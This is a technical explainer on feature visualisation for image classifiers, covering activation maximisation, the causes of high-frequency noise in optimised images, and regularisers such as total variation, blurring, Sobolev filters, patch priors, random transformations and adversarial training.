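# Regularisers for feature visualisation and the interpretability cost of learned generators

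## Making an image that excites a neuron, and why it comes out as noise

Feature visualisation is a way of finding out what some part of a trained neural network responds to by making and examining a picture that excites that part strongly. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. These networks pass the pixels of a photograph through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the previous layer, until the last layer produces one score per category, such as "goose" or "school bus". The intermediate numbers have no labels. Training adjusts millions of internal weights until the final scores are right, and nobody chooses what the intermediate numbers represent.

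Neuroscientists also look for images that excite a neuron. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat one image after another while recording from its visual cortex, until they found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. An artificial network is easier to study because all its weights are known, so a researcher can calculate which change to the image would raise a neuron's response instead of trying images until one works.

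### Climbing the gradient

A unit is the part of the network under investigation, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. For example, a very simple unit might read only two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, and compute 2x₁ − x₂. If both pixels start at 0.1, the activation is 0.1. The gradient lists how fast the activation rises as each pixel rises, which here is (2, −1). Brightening the first pixel therefore raises the activation twice as much as darkening the second by the same amount. Activation maximisation repeatedly moves the pixels a little way along the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the first step changes the pixels to 0.3 and 0.0, which raises the activation to 0.6.

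In a deep network, the activation is a long chain of such sums with nonlinear functions between them, so the gradient changes as the image changes and the program has to recompute it at every step. It does this with backpropagation, the algorithm also used in ordinary training. Activation maximisation uses the gradient to change the image instead of the weights, which stay fixed.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, using small networks trained on 28×28-pixel handwritten digits and 12×12-pixel patches of natural images. They started with an image of random values between 0 and 1 and followed the gradient until the activation stopped rising by much. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average norm (the overall size of the pixel values) of the training images. Without rescaling, the pixels in the two-pixel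 example can go to plus and minus infinity, and the activation also grows without limit. To their surprise, nine random starting points mostly led to the same pattern for a given unit. This no longer held on 20×20 patches, and they warned that larger images might have no such simple answer.

Later work mostly swapped the rescaling for a penalty. The general problem is to find the image x that maximises

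L(x) − λR(x)

where L is the unit's activation, R is the regulariser, a number that grows as the image becomes less acceptable, and λ sets how much the regulariser counts. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used a class score for L and the sum of squared pixel values for R. With that penalty the two-pixel problem has a finite answer, (2, −1)/(2λ). At λ = 0.5 this is (2, −1), the unit's own weights drawn as a picture, which is just what one would want to see. A larger λ shrinks the image, and Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, found that too strong a pull towards zero made the optimisation fail. They also dropped the explicit penalty in favour of an operation on the image after each step, a slight blur for instance. This is more general, because the operation need not correspond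 to the gradient of any R.

### Which number to maximise

L can be almost any number the network computes. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) list as options a neuron at one position in the image, a whole channel (the same neuron repeated at every position), an entire layer, and a class output. More recent work often targets a direction, which is a weighted mixture of neurons. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximises the match between a layer's activations and a vector that represents a concept such as "boat". *SALVE* (2025) maximises one feature of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a layer's activations as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

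A classifier computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A class's probability can therefore rise because the other scores fall. If three classes all score 2, each has probability 1/3. Lowering two of the scores to −2 raises the third class's probability to 0.96, though its own score has not changed and the image may contain no more of that class than before. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score for this reason. Olah and colleagues also got better images that way, but suspect that the softmax may simply be hard to optimise through. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives a possible reason for this difficulty. The softmax gradient includes the class's probability as a factor, so it is tiny at the start, when one class among 1,000 has a probability near 0.001.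 Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes the factor. Maximising the raw score is not selective, however, so an image that maximises "hartebeest" is likely to excite "impala" too.

### Why not look at real photographs?

An easier way to see what excites a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those with the highest activation. These dataset examples have the advantage of being real, but they can be hard to interpret. If a unit's top photograph shows a bird on a branch, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. An optimised image contains, in principle, only what raised the activation, since pixels that make no difference to the unit have a gradient of zero and keep their starting values. Olah and colleagues argue for optimisation because it separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them.

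The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a case where this helped. They optimised images until a captioning network produced the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got trees and branches but no bird. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the caption still mentioned a bird. (They made the synthetic images with a learned generator, a separate network trained on photographs, so this is not evidence for plain pixel optimisation.) Top photographs can also miss part of what a unit does. One channel that Yosinski and colleagues examined responded most strongly to dog faces but also responded to flowers. Its nine top photographs contained no flowers, while the optimised images partly showed them.

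Optimised images can also mislead, because each one shows a single extreme case. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose optimised image, with two eyes and downward-curving edges, suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimised several images at once and rewarded them for differing, some had no eyes, which made fur texture seem the more likely explanation. The photographs supported this, as they included a spoon of roughly the right colour and texture. Optimised images are therefore best used alongside photographs.

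### Where the noise comes from

All this assumes that a person can recognise something in the optimised image. Without a regulariser, they usually can't. The activation climbs very high, but the image looks like static, full of high-frequency patterns (detail that changes sharply from one pixel to the next). In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) followed the gradient on AlexNet, a standard classifier of the time, until the network gave the target class a probability of 99.99%. The images were mostly unrecognisable.

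The image comes out as noise partly because photographs make up a tiny share of possible inputs, which for AlexNet consist of 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 numbers each, and the objective alone does not keep the search close to photographs. A classifier learns only to divide images among categories. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the area that real members of the class occupy, so an image deep inside the region but far from any photograph still gets a near-certain score.

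The same freedom produces adversarial examples, which are photographs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the network give a wrong label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described them first. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attribute them to the largely linear behaviour of these networks, which could be enough to explain them. If a unit's response is roughly a weighted sum of those 154,587 numbers, with weights of average size 0.1, then shifting every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the response adds only 0.001 per number on average, but about 155 in total. Wherever the signs of the weights vary from pixel to pixel, the shifts look like noise. Gradient ascent can turn a photograph into an adversarial example, but when it starts from random pixels it tends to end in static.

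None of this explains why the static so often has a regular grid in it. For that one has to follow the gradient back to the pixels. Most image networks shrink the picture as they go, and one way to do so is strided convolution, in which a small window of weights moves across the image two pixels at a time. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give a minimal case: a 16×16 image of ones and a 2×2 window with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each pixel meets only one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed output is the window itself, repeated like a tile:

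```
+1 +1 +1 +1 ...
+1 -1 +1 -1 ...
+1 +1 +1 +1 ...
+1 -1 +1 -1 ...
```

Even when the image is blank, the gradient has a pattern that repeats every two pixels. Overlapping windows make it more uneven. With a window three pixels wide and a stride of two, some pixels fall under two windows and their neighbours under one. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) shows that in two dimensions the ratio grows to four to one.

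Max pooling, the other common way of shrinking the picture, keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. On the way back, the whole gradient goes to the position that held that value. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured the high-frequency content of gradients layer by layer in ResNet50, a widely used classifier, and found a jump at every max-pooling step. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, and replacing max pooling with average pooling made a clear difference. The paper studied heat maps of important pixels, but activation maximisation follows the same gradient. So a good part of the pattern comes from the architecture rather than from what the unit learned.

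Yosinski and colleagues tentatively offer a different explanation. In the first layer of their networks, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest edges averaged 5.4, probably because natural images hold more energy in coarse detail. The fine filters therefore need larger connection weights to have any real effect on the next layer. During backpropagation, those weights multiply the gradient and bias it towards fine detail.

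How much each cause contributes is unsettled. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied the 2017 recipe of Olah and colleagues, including its countermeasures, to a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that has no max-pooling stages. The resulting images had much more high-frequency energy than photographs do, but images from VGG, an older network that uses max pooling heavily, did not. Pooling is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

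Recent work still faces this problem. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimises images to excite the face area in a model that predicts human cortical activity. When the optimisation started at full resolution, the predicted activity there was 3.59 times the average of the other regions. When it started at 64 pixels and moved up through 128 to 256, the ratio was 13.33, presumably because the overall layout was in place before fine detail became available. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies the method to diffusion models (image generators that remove noise step by step), needs four techniques to counter high-frequency noise.

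### How far to constrain the image

Every remedy gives up some of the freedom that made optimisation attractive. Olah and colleagues order the remedies by how strongly they constrain the image, from no regularisation, through penalties on high frequencies, random transformations and learned priors (models of what real images look like, fitted to real images), to dataset examples, which are not synthesised at all. Near the unconstrained end, everything in the image is there because it raised the activation, but the image may be a pattern that no photograph will ever contain, which makes it a poor guide to the network in ordinary use. Near the other end, the images look real, but it is again hard to tell whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. A prior fitted to photographs of birds on branches can add the branch whether or not the unit responds to it.

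Ordering regularisers by strength is useful, but it hides differences in kind. Some penalise the image, either by adding a term R such as total variation, the summed difference between neighbouring pixels, or by blurring the image slightly at each step. These methods suppress real edges along with the noise, because edges are high-frequency too.

Perturbing the image means shifting, rotating or rescaling it at random before each step, so that gradient ascent favours whatever excites the unit across many slightly different views. A one-pixel shift leaves a wheel recognisable, but it moves a grid with a period of two pixels out of line with the network's stride, and the artefacts from different positions partly cancel.

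Re-parameterising changes the numbers that the program adjusts but not the objective. The two pixels of the earlier example can be written as x₁ = s + 0.1d and x₂ = s − 0.1d, where s is the brightness they share and d controls the difference. Any pair of pixel values is still possible. The activation 2x₁ − x₂ becomes s + 0.3d, and its gradient is (1, 0.3). A step along this gradient brightens the pixels by 1.03 and 0.97 times the step size, whereas the plain gradient moved them in opposite directions, by 2 and −1. Olah and colleagues point out that re-parameterising doesn't change which images are best, only which of them gradient ascent reaches, and they were unsure whether to call it a regulariser. Pixel-coordinate networks, small networks that compute a pixel's colour from its position, also re-parameterise the image.

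Restricting the image with a trained model also changes the variables being optimised. A learned generator G produces the pixels, and the program adjusts G's input. In the version described in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, that input is a code of 4,096 numbers, which replaces 154,587 pixel values. Whereas s and d could produce any pair of pixels, the code can produce only images that G is able to generate, and G was trained on photographs. Apart from dataset examples, the results look the most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts of them are due to the unit.

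## Smoothness penalties and neighbouring-pixel colour terms

The simplest regularisers depend only on the image, not on the network under study. Some limit how large pixel values can become, and others limit how much neighbouring pixels can differ.

### Limits on pixel size

The L2 penalty, which Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013, is the sum of the squared pixel values. They had trained their network on images with the average training image subtracted, so zero stood for the average colour and the penalty pulled every pixel towards that colour rather than black. They started the optimisation from an image of zeros and added the average image back at the end.

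The gradient of λx² is 2λx, so each step of size η subtracts 2ηλx from a pixel, which multiplies it by 1 − 2ηλ. A program can therefore leave out the penalty and shrink the image a little at every step instead. With a factor of 0.99, a pixel that the activation gradient pushes up by g at every step stops rising at 99g, because 0.99 × (99g + g) = 99g. Nguyen and colleagues used this factor in their 2014 work on fooling images. The images became more recognisable, and the network's average confidence in them fell from over 99.99% to 98.6%.

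Squaring also penalises quite ordinary pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, use a higher power, the α-norm. Their penalty is the average over all pixels of

(‖x_p‖ / B)^α

where ‖x_p‖ is the length of a pixel's red-green-blue vector and B is a typical length. With α = 6, their usual setting, a pixel at half the typical length costs 1/64, a typical one costs 1, and one at twice the typical length costs 64. With α = 2 the costs would be 1/4, 1 and 4. The sixth power leaves ordinary pixels almost free and comes down hard on extreme ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi also rule out anything longer than 2B, but that limit was not enough by itself, since pixels then tended to saturate.

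Penalties on the size of pixel values do little about noise. A checkerboard row with the values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and a sharp edge with the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 contain the same pixels in a different order, so these penalties give them the same score. A penalty has to compare neighbouring pixels to tell the two apart.

### Total variation

The usual way to compare neighbours is total variation. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, trace it to Rudin, Osher and Fatemi, who introduced it for image restoration in 1992. Mahendran and Vedaldi brought it to neural networks in November 2014, in a paper on inversion, which means reconstructing an image from the activations it produced in some layer. Their general form is

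TV(x) = Σ ( (x[v, u+1] − x[v, u])² + (x[v+1, u] − x[v, u])² )^(β/2)

where the sum runs over all rows v, columns u and colour channels. With β = 1 this is total variation proper, and in a single row of pixels it is just the sum of the absolute differences. With β = 2 it is the sum of the squared differences. The name covers both in this literature. Mahendran and Vedaldi's own default is β = 2, and a footnote in their 2016 paper concedes that the "TV norm" of the earlier one was really the quadratic norm.

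The choice of β matters for edges, as three rows of four pixels show:

| Row | Pixel values | Squared pixel values | Squared differences | Absolute differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 1.36 | 1.08 | 1.8 |
| Ramp | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Edge | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

Suppose the checkerboard raises a unit's activation by 0.5 more than the ramp does. Without a penalty, activation maximisation favours the checkerboard. The squared penalty reverses this preference when λ × (1.08 − 0.12) exceeds 0.5, or above λ ≈ 0.52. The absolute penalty reverses it above λ ≈ 0.42.

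The edge and the ramp both climb from 0.2 to 0.8, but the squared penalty for the edge is three times as large. At λ = 0.52 the difference offsets 0.125 of activation, so if a sharp edge activates a unit more strongly, but only by 0.1, the optimised image will show a soft gradient. In general, the squared penalty for a climb of height h over n equal steps is h²/n, so spreading the climb over more steps always lowers it. The absolute penalty is h for any number of steps, which makes it clearly better in this respect.

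When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted a layer of AlexNet with the absolute penalty (β = 1), the image came out covered in small spikes. A pixel that stands 1 above its surroundings differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours, so the absolute penalty and the squared penalty (β = 2) are both 4, counting each neighbouring pair separately. Raising the four neighbours to 0.25 turns the spike into a low mound. This lowers the squared penalty to 3 but raises the absolute penalty to 6, because twelve more pairs now differ. The absolute penalty therefore favours isolated spikes wherever the gradient is concentrated on particular pixels, as it is in a network with strided layers. The spikes disappeared at β = 1.5 and β = 2, but the image was blurrier.

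The absolute penalty is also awkward to optimise. Its slope is +1 or −1 however small the difference between neighbouring pixels, and is undefined where they are equal. Baust and colleagues note that a program must therefore either add a small constant or use a specialised solver.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also showed 13 people unfamiliar with this research pairs of images reconstructed from the same AlexNet layer with no regularisation, a little, or a lot, and asked which image's content was easier to understand. At every layer people preferred at least some regularisation, and for very deep layers they strongly preferred a lot. The study was small, and it tested inversion, so it supports using the penalties in activation maximisation only by analogy. It also measured only how easy the images were to understand, and an easily understood image can still misrepresent the unit.

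Strong regularisation made reconstructions from early layers much less accurate but hardly affected those from deep layers. Early layers retain fine detail, which the penalty removes. For inversion, Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore weighted the match to the activations 300 times more heavily in AlexNet's early layers than in its last ones. The same reason favours weaker smoothing when visualising early units.

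### Blurring the image

A program can blur the image slightly after each step instead of penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. In an appendix to their fooling-images paper of December 2014, Nguyen and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur of radius 0.3 after every gradient step, multiplied the pixel values by 0.999, and set the weakest fifth of the pixels to zero. Their 2019 survey cites Yosinski and colleagues for the idea, although that paper came out six months after the fooling-images paper.

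Yosinski and colleagues reduced the computation needed for blurring by doing it only every few steps. The combined width of repeated blurs grows with the square root of their number, so 25 blurs of width 1 have about the same effect as one blur of width 5. They then tried 300 random combinations of shrinking, blurring and two rules for setting pixels to zero. One rule zeroed pixels with small values, and the other zeroed pixels that contributed little to the activation, estimated by multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient. The best single setting was nearly pure blurring, with a width of 1 every four steps, shrinkage of 0.01% per step and no zeroing. They also kept three other settings, including one without blur that brought out fine detail and one that set the weakest half of the pixels to zero, leaving a sparse set of important regions. They advise looking at all four images together,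 which is sensible because different details are lost under each setting.

Blurring looks like a different kind of operation from a penalty, but *Feature Visualization* points out that it is equivalent to an L2 penalty weighted by frequency. To see this, write the image as a sum of waves. A wave of frequency f completes f cycles per pixel, so in an image 224 pixels wide the coarsest has f = 1/224 and the finest, which alternates from one pixel to the next, has f = 1/2. A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies each wave's height by

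m(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

Now take an L2 penalty that gives each wave its own weight w(f). By the same calculation as for pixels, one step of size η multiplies the wave's height by 1 − 2ηλw(f). The two operations are identical if

w(f) = (1 − m(f)) / (2ηλ)

For coarse waves, this weight grows with the square of the frequency, whereas the ordinary L2 penalty weights every wave equally. A single blur with σ = 1 removes about 99% of the finest wave, 27% of a wave that repeats every eight pixels, and 0.04% of the coarsest.

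The formula also explains a result from Nguyen and colleagues. When they lowered the step size and blurred slightly more heavily, regularisation became far stronger and many classes never reached 99% confidence, though some images were clearer. With a fixed blur, a smaller step size η implies a larger λ, so changing the step size in a recipe that uses blurring also changes the strength of the regulariser.

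The squared-difference penalty has a similar weight, 4·sin²(πf) for a wave of frequency f, because shifting the wave by one pixel and subtracting the original leaves a wave whose squared height is that many times the original's. For the finest wave the weight is 4. In the checkerboard row, each pixel is 0.3 from the average, and the squared difference between two neighbours is 0.36, which equals 4 × 0.3². For the coarsest wave in a 224-pixel image the weight is about 0.00079, so the penalty on the finest pattern is about 5,000 times the penalty on the coarsest one of the same height.

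Smoothness penalties penalise high frequencies most, which reduces noise but also blurs edges. Across a sharp edge, the differences between neighbouring pixels are zero everywhere except at one point, and a single isolated value contains every frequency equally. The penalty on an edge is therefore spread evenly over all frequencies, and half of it falls on the waves that make the edge sharp, which repeat in fewer than four pixels. A penalty that depends only on frequency cannot separate these waves from noise at the same frequency, whatever its weight λ. Fine texture is suppressed more than edges because most of it lies at high frequencies. If a unit responds to a weave or to thin stripes, a heavily smoothed image may show a vague patch of colour, and the viewer cannot tell from the image that the regulariser has removed the pattern the unit responds to.

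### Filters that spare edges

Tyka (2016), in *Class visualization with bilateral filters*, replaced the Gaussian blur with a bilateral filter, which also averages each pixel with its neighbours but gives less weight to neighbours of a different colour. If the colour weight is a Gaussian of width 0.1, a neighbour that differs by 0.05 gets a weight of 0.88, while one across an edge from 0.2 to 0.8 gets almost none. The filter therefore smooths weak noise but preserves edges. Tyka credits Audun Øygard and Kyle McDonald with the earlier use of blurring for class images. He showed images for seven GoogLeNet classes but published no settings or measurements.

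A strong checkerboard of 0.2 and 0.8 has the same steps of 0.6 as the edge, so the filter should preserve both. It can suppress a checkerboard only while the pattern is faint, so the program has to apply it from the start and often enough to remove the pattern faster than the gradient strengthens it. This may be why *Feature Visualization* credits the bilateral filter with only a slight improvement over blurring. The user also has to choose the colour tolerance, and the right value depends on how strong the artefacts are.

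Baust and colleagues put most of these methods into one formula. Their update is

x ← K₁ ∗ (x + η · K₂ ∗ g)

where g is the activation gradient, K₁ and K₂ are smoothing kernels, and ∗ means smoothing with that kernel. If K₁ is a Gaussian and K₂ does nothing, this is the image blurring described above, which they show to be equivalent to the squared-difference penalty. (By the formula for w(f), the match is close for coarse waves and looser for fine ones.) If K₂ is the Gaussian, the program blurs the gradient and leaves the image alone. Smoothing the image compounds over time, so detail added a hundred steps ago has gone through the kernel a hundred times, while a smoothed gradient goes through it once.

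Their own contribution is a different kernel, the Sobolev filter. It gets its name from Sobolev spaces, in which the size of a function depends on its slopes as well as its values. In terms of waves, it multiplies each one by

1 / (1 + γ · 4·sin²(πf))

where γ sets the strength. The same sin² factor turns up because, of all images u, the filtered version of an image x is the one that minimises the squared distance to x plus γ times the squared neighbour differences of u. The filter is the squared penalty solved in a single step. With γ = 0.5 it treats coarse waves almost exactly as a Gaussian of width 1 does. A wave that repeats every eight pixels keeps 77% of its height, against 73% under the Gaussian. But the finest wave keeps a third of its height, where the Gaussian leaves about 1%. The Sobolev filter therefore keeps edges crisper, and it also lets more noise through.

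The experiments support the first half of that claim. Baust and colleagues generated images of the "king crab" class from VGG19, and the Sobolev filter gave sharper detail than the Gaussian in every variant of the formula. Smoothing the gradient alone produced only fine detail, while smoothing the image produced both coarse and fine structure. Some of the king crab images also contained people holding the crab, as many of the training photographs do. Results for "daisy" on three networks were similar. The two newer networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, were slightly harder to visualise, and adding random shifts and several image scales made no significant difference.

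The evidence for all of this is visual, apart from one test of inversion, which measured how often one network recognised the objects in 1,000 images reconstructed from another network's activations. For images reconstructed from VGG19, DenseNet121 got 44.0% right with total variation, 43.5% with a Sobolev-smoothed gradient, and 13.8% when the Sobolev filter smoothed both the gradient and the image. For images reconstructed from DenseNet121, VGG19 scored 5.9%, 4.5% and 10.4%. The heaviest smoothing was by far the worst in the first case and the best in the second, so these figures do not support a single choice of filter for all networks. The test also left out Gaussian blurring, which the Sobolev filter was meant to improve on.

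### Colours from real patches

Smoothness penalties leave the overall colour of an image almost unconstrained, because they penalise coarse patterns very little. The network under study often doesn't determine the colour either. In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) swapped the red, green and blue channels of a photograph and used each version as the starting point for an inversion. The six resulting images had wildly different colours, but their activations in the last pooling layer were all within 1% of the original's. Since neither the network nor the penalty determines the colour scheme, it depends on where the optimisation starts.

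Their remedy was to compare the image with pieces of real photographs. The regulariser has three terms:

R(x) = a·‖x‖² + b·‖∇x‖² + c·Σ_p ‖x_p − d_p‖²

The first term is the L2 penalty and the second is the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In the third, x_p is a patch of the image and d_p is the most similar patch in a database of real patches, so the term grows as the image's patches become less like those in the database. Before comparing patches, the program normalises them by the mean and spread of the image they came from, because the odd colours of the half-finished image would otherwise lead to poor matches. It then alternates between finding the nearest real patch for each position and adjusting the image with those matches fixed.

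Wei and colleagues tested this on 100 photographs by inverting the last pooling layer and measuring how far the result was from the original, relative to the original's size. The error was 0.32 with the patch term. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method had an error of 0.51 when it started from noise and 0.45 when it started from an image built from the same patch database. The 0.45 figure is the fairer comparison, and it shows that most of the gain came from using the patches throughout, not just at the start. Class images have no original to compare with, and Wei and colleagues offer only side-by-side pictures, in which theirs look more natural.

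Unlike the other terms in this section, the patch term uses data. *Feature Visualization* describes the patches as coming from the training set and groups the method with learned priors. For class images, Wei and colleagues took them from validation images *of the same class*. The term therefore makes an image for "orange" partly resemble photographs of oranges, whatever the network has learned about them. Its influence is limited because the patches are small and the activation still determines which ones fit together, but the natural colours in such an image are weak evidence about the network. The inversion experiment avoids part of this problem because it retrieves patches with similar activations from a database of a million, whatever their class.

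Even with the patch term, these regularisers make the image match the local statistics of photographs but do nothing for its overall layout, as Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey. An image for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of shiny green skin and no whole pepper. The network may have learned only the skin, or separate changes to individual pixels may add more skin far more easily than they assemble a pepper. Nguyen and colleagues list partial fixes, such as concentrating the changes near the centre or starting from an average of training images, but note that these rely on heuristics and add settings to tune.

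### A recent recipe

Researchers still use the basic penalties, usually in combination. *SALVE* (December 2025) visualises features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the final pooled activations of ResNet-18, a small image classifier. For a feature with activation φ(x), it maximises

φ(x) − λ₁·‖x‖² − λ₂·TV(x)

with TV in the square-root form, β = 1, computed separately for each colour channel. This is the version that produced spikes for Mahendran and Vedaldi. *SALVE* also pads, shifts, scales and rotates the image at random before each step, which should make it harder for a spike to stay lined up with the network's strides.

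For a feature associated with golf balls, the image starts as noise, develops round shapes and ends up covered in objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Dimples are fairly fine detail, so the penalties did not smooth away all the detail that matters for this feature. *SALVE* also draws heat maps of where in a photograph a feature responds, and it edits the classifier's weights to see what a feature does. Suppressing the feature for "church" cut the network's accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. An edit like this tests the feature directly, without any image prior, but it shows only that the feature matters for churches, not what in a church activates it.

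## Random transformations during optimisation, and robustly trained networks

Random transformations are more selective than smoothness penalties. At each step, the program computes the activation on a randomly shifted, scaled or rotated copy of the image, with each alteration kept small. It then backpropagates through the transformation and changes the original image in a way that would raise the activation on that copy. Because each step uses a different copy, changes that help in most copies add up, while changes that help in only one mostly cancel.

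Written as a formula, the program looks for the image x that maximises

E_τ[ L(τ(x)) ] − λR(x)

where τ is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen set and E_τ is the average over all draws. No program computes this average exactly. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, draw one transformation per step. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, draw several and add up the activations. Either way, hundreds of steps approximate the average.

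### A checkerboard and a one-pixel shift

Suppose a unit reads a row of eight pixels with the weights 3, −1, 3, −1, 1, −3, 1, −3. The weights are the sum of a broad pattern (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) and a checkerboard twice as strong (2, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2). Pixels can take values from −1 to 1, and a pixel pushed off the right end of the row comes back in on the left.

| Image | Activation | After a one-pixel shift | Average |
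|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard: 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 16 | −16 | 0 |
| Broad shape: 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Without shifts, the checkerboard is the best possible image for this unit. If the program shifts the row by one pixel on half of the steps, the average gradient is (1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, −1, 0). The checkerboard cancels out, and the broad shape remains with slightly softer edges.

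For a unit this simple, random shifting amounts to smoothing the gradient. A real channel differs because it repeats the same detector across the image. If it detects fine stripes wherever they fall, it responds as strongly after the shift as before, so the stripes survive, whereas a total-variation penalty would fade them. Shifting removes detail that has to line up exactly with the network's strides.

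Scaling and rotation disturb this alignment too. Stretching by 5% turns 20 pixels into 21, so a checkerboard that is in step with the strides at one point is out of step 20 pixels away. Rotating by 5 degrees moves a pixel sideways by about one pixel for every 11 pixels of distance from the centre. Both operations also put pixels between grid positions, where the program typically averages the neighbours, slightly blurring the finest detail.

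### The 2017 recipe

*Feature Visualization* credits jitter, meaning small random shifts, to work by Mordvintsev and colleagues in 2015. Its own images mostly come from a longer sequence, which the program applies at every step in this order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Jitter it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
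4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Jitter it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The first jitter comes before the rotation, so the image turns about a slightly different point each time. There are 55 combinations of scale and angle, so in a run of 2,560 steps each comes up about 47 times, with different shifts. The article reports that even small transformations are very effective for images, especially when combined with a more general regulariser against high frequencies. Its recipe also optimises the image in coordinates other than pixels, so the results aren't due to the transformations alone.

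Random transformations also lower the activation that the optimised images reach. Fel and colleagues measured this on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. With the 2017 method, class images reached an average score of 3.22 with transformations and 12.4 without. The images made with transformations were closer to photographs, with a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 259.0 against 312.5. FID compares two sets of images by the activations they produce in a standard classifier, and lower means more alike. Removing the random crops or the added noise from their own method also raised the score and worsened the FID. The extra activation reached without transformations thus comes from patterns that small changes to the image destroy.

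### Deeper networks and vision transformers

Fel and colleagues call it common knowledge that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations, but they give no measurements to support this. They do report that the 2017 method fails on modern architectures however many transformations one applies. Their benchmark used all ten from the software library that implements the method. They suspect the failure comes from the method's choice of coordinates, which boosts low frequencies by a fixed factor but eventually lets high frequencies through in very deep networks.

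Ghiasi and colleagues had more success with vision transformers using a different set of transformations. They jittered the image, multiplied it by a random factor between about 0.37 and 2.7, shifted each colour channel by a random amount, and added random noise to every pixel, while keeping a total-variation penalty. Unlike shifting the image, adding noise has no effect on the average activation of a linear unit such as the one with eight weights, because the noise averages to zero. It helps only because real networks are nonlinear, and a pattern that depends on exact pixel values can stop activating a unit once noise disturbs them.

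Ghiasi and colleagues got readable pictures from the feed-forward layers, which use 3,072 numbers for each square patch of the image. The keys, queries and values, which the network uses to pass information between patches, have only 768 numbers per patch, and their pictures remained full of high-frequency patterns. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the network packs many concepts into each of these 768 numbers. If so, no set of transformations would produce a clear picture, because each number represents more than one concept.

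It can be hard to tell a failed regulariser from a real property of the network. Zhu and Cangelosi used random jitter, scaling and rotation for 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. All four gave red and black spots for "ladybug", but the transformer's images were more abstract and diffuse. They attribute this to the transformer's reliance on global attention instead of local filters. The difference could equally be the failure that Fel and colleagues describe, and the images alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Visualisations of convolutional networks also remain flawed, and in *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) complain of repetitive patterns and artefacts that people cannot recognise.

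### Making the network robust

Random transformations make the image robust to small changes. Adversarial training makes the network robust instead. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average error on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst nearby version of each image:

minimise over θ the average of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} loss(x + δ, y)

Here x is a training image, y its label and δ a change of size at most ε. Before each weight update, the program takes a few gradient steps on the image to find a damaging δ.

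Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained a ResNet-50 in this way, with seven steps per image and ε = 3. The size of a change is its L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of a 224×224 colour image, a change of size 3 is less than 1% of the range from black to white. They then ran activation maximisation on units in the layer before the class scores, with no penalty, blur or transformation, taking 200 steps of length 1 from photographs or noise. These steps can change each number by up to about half of its range on average, which is enough to replace the starting image almost entirely.

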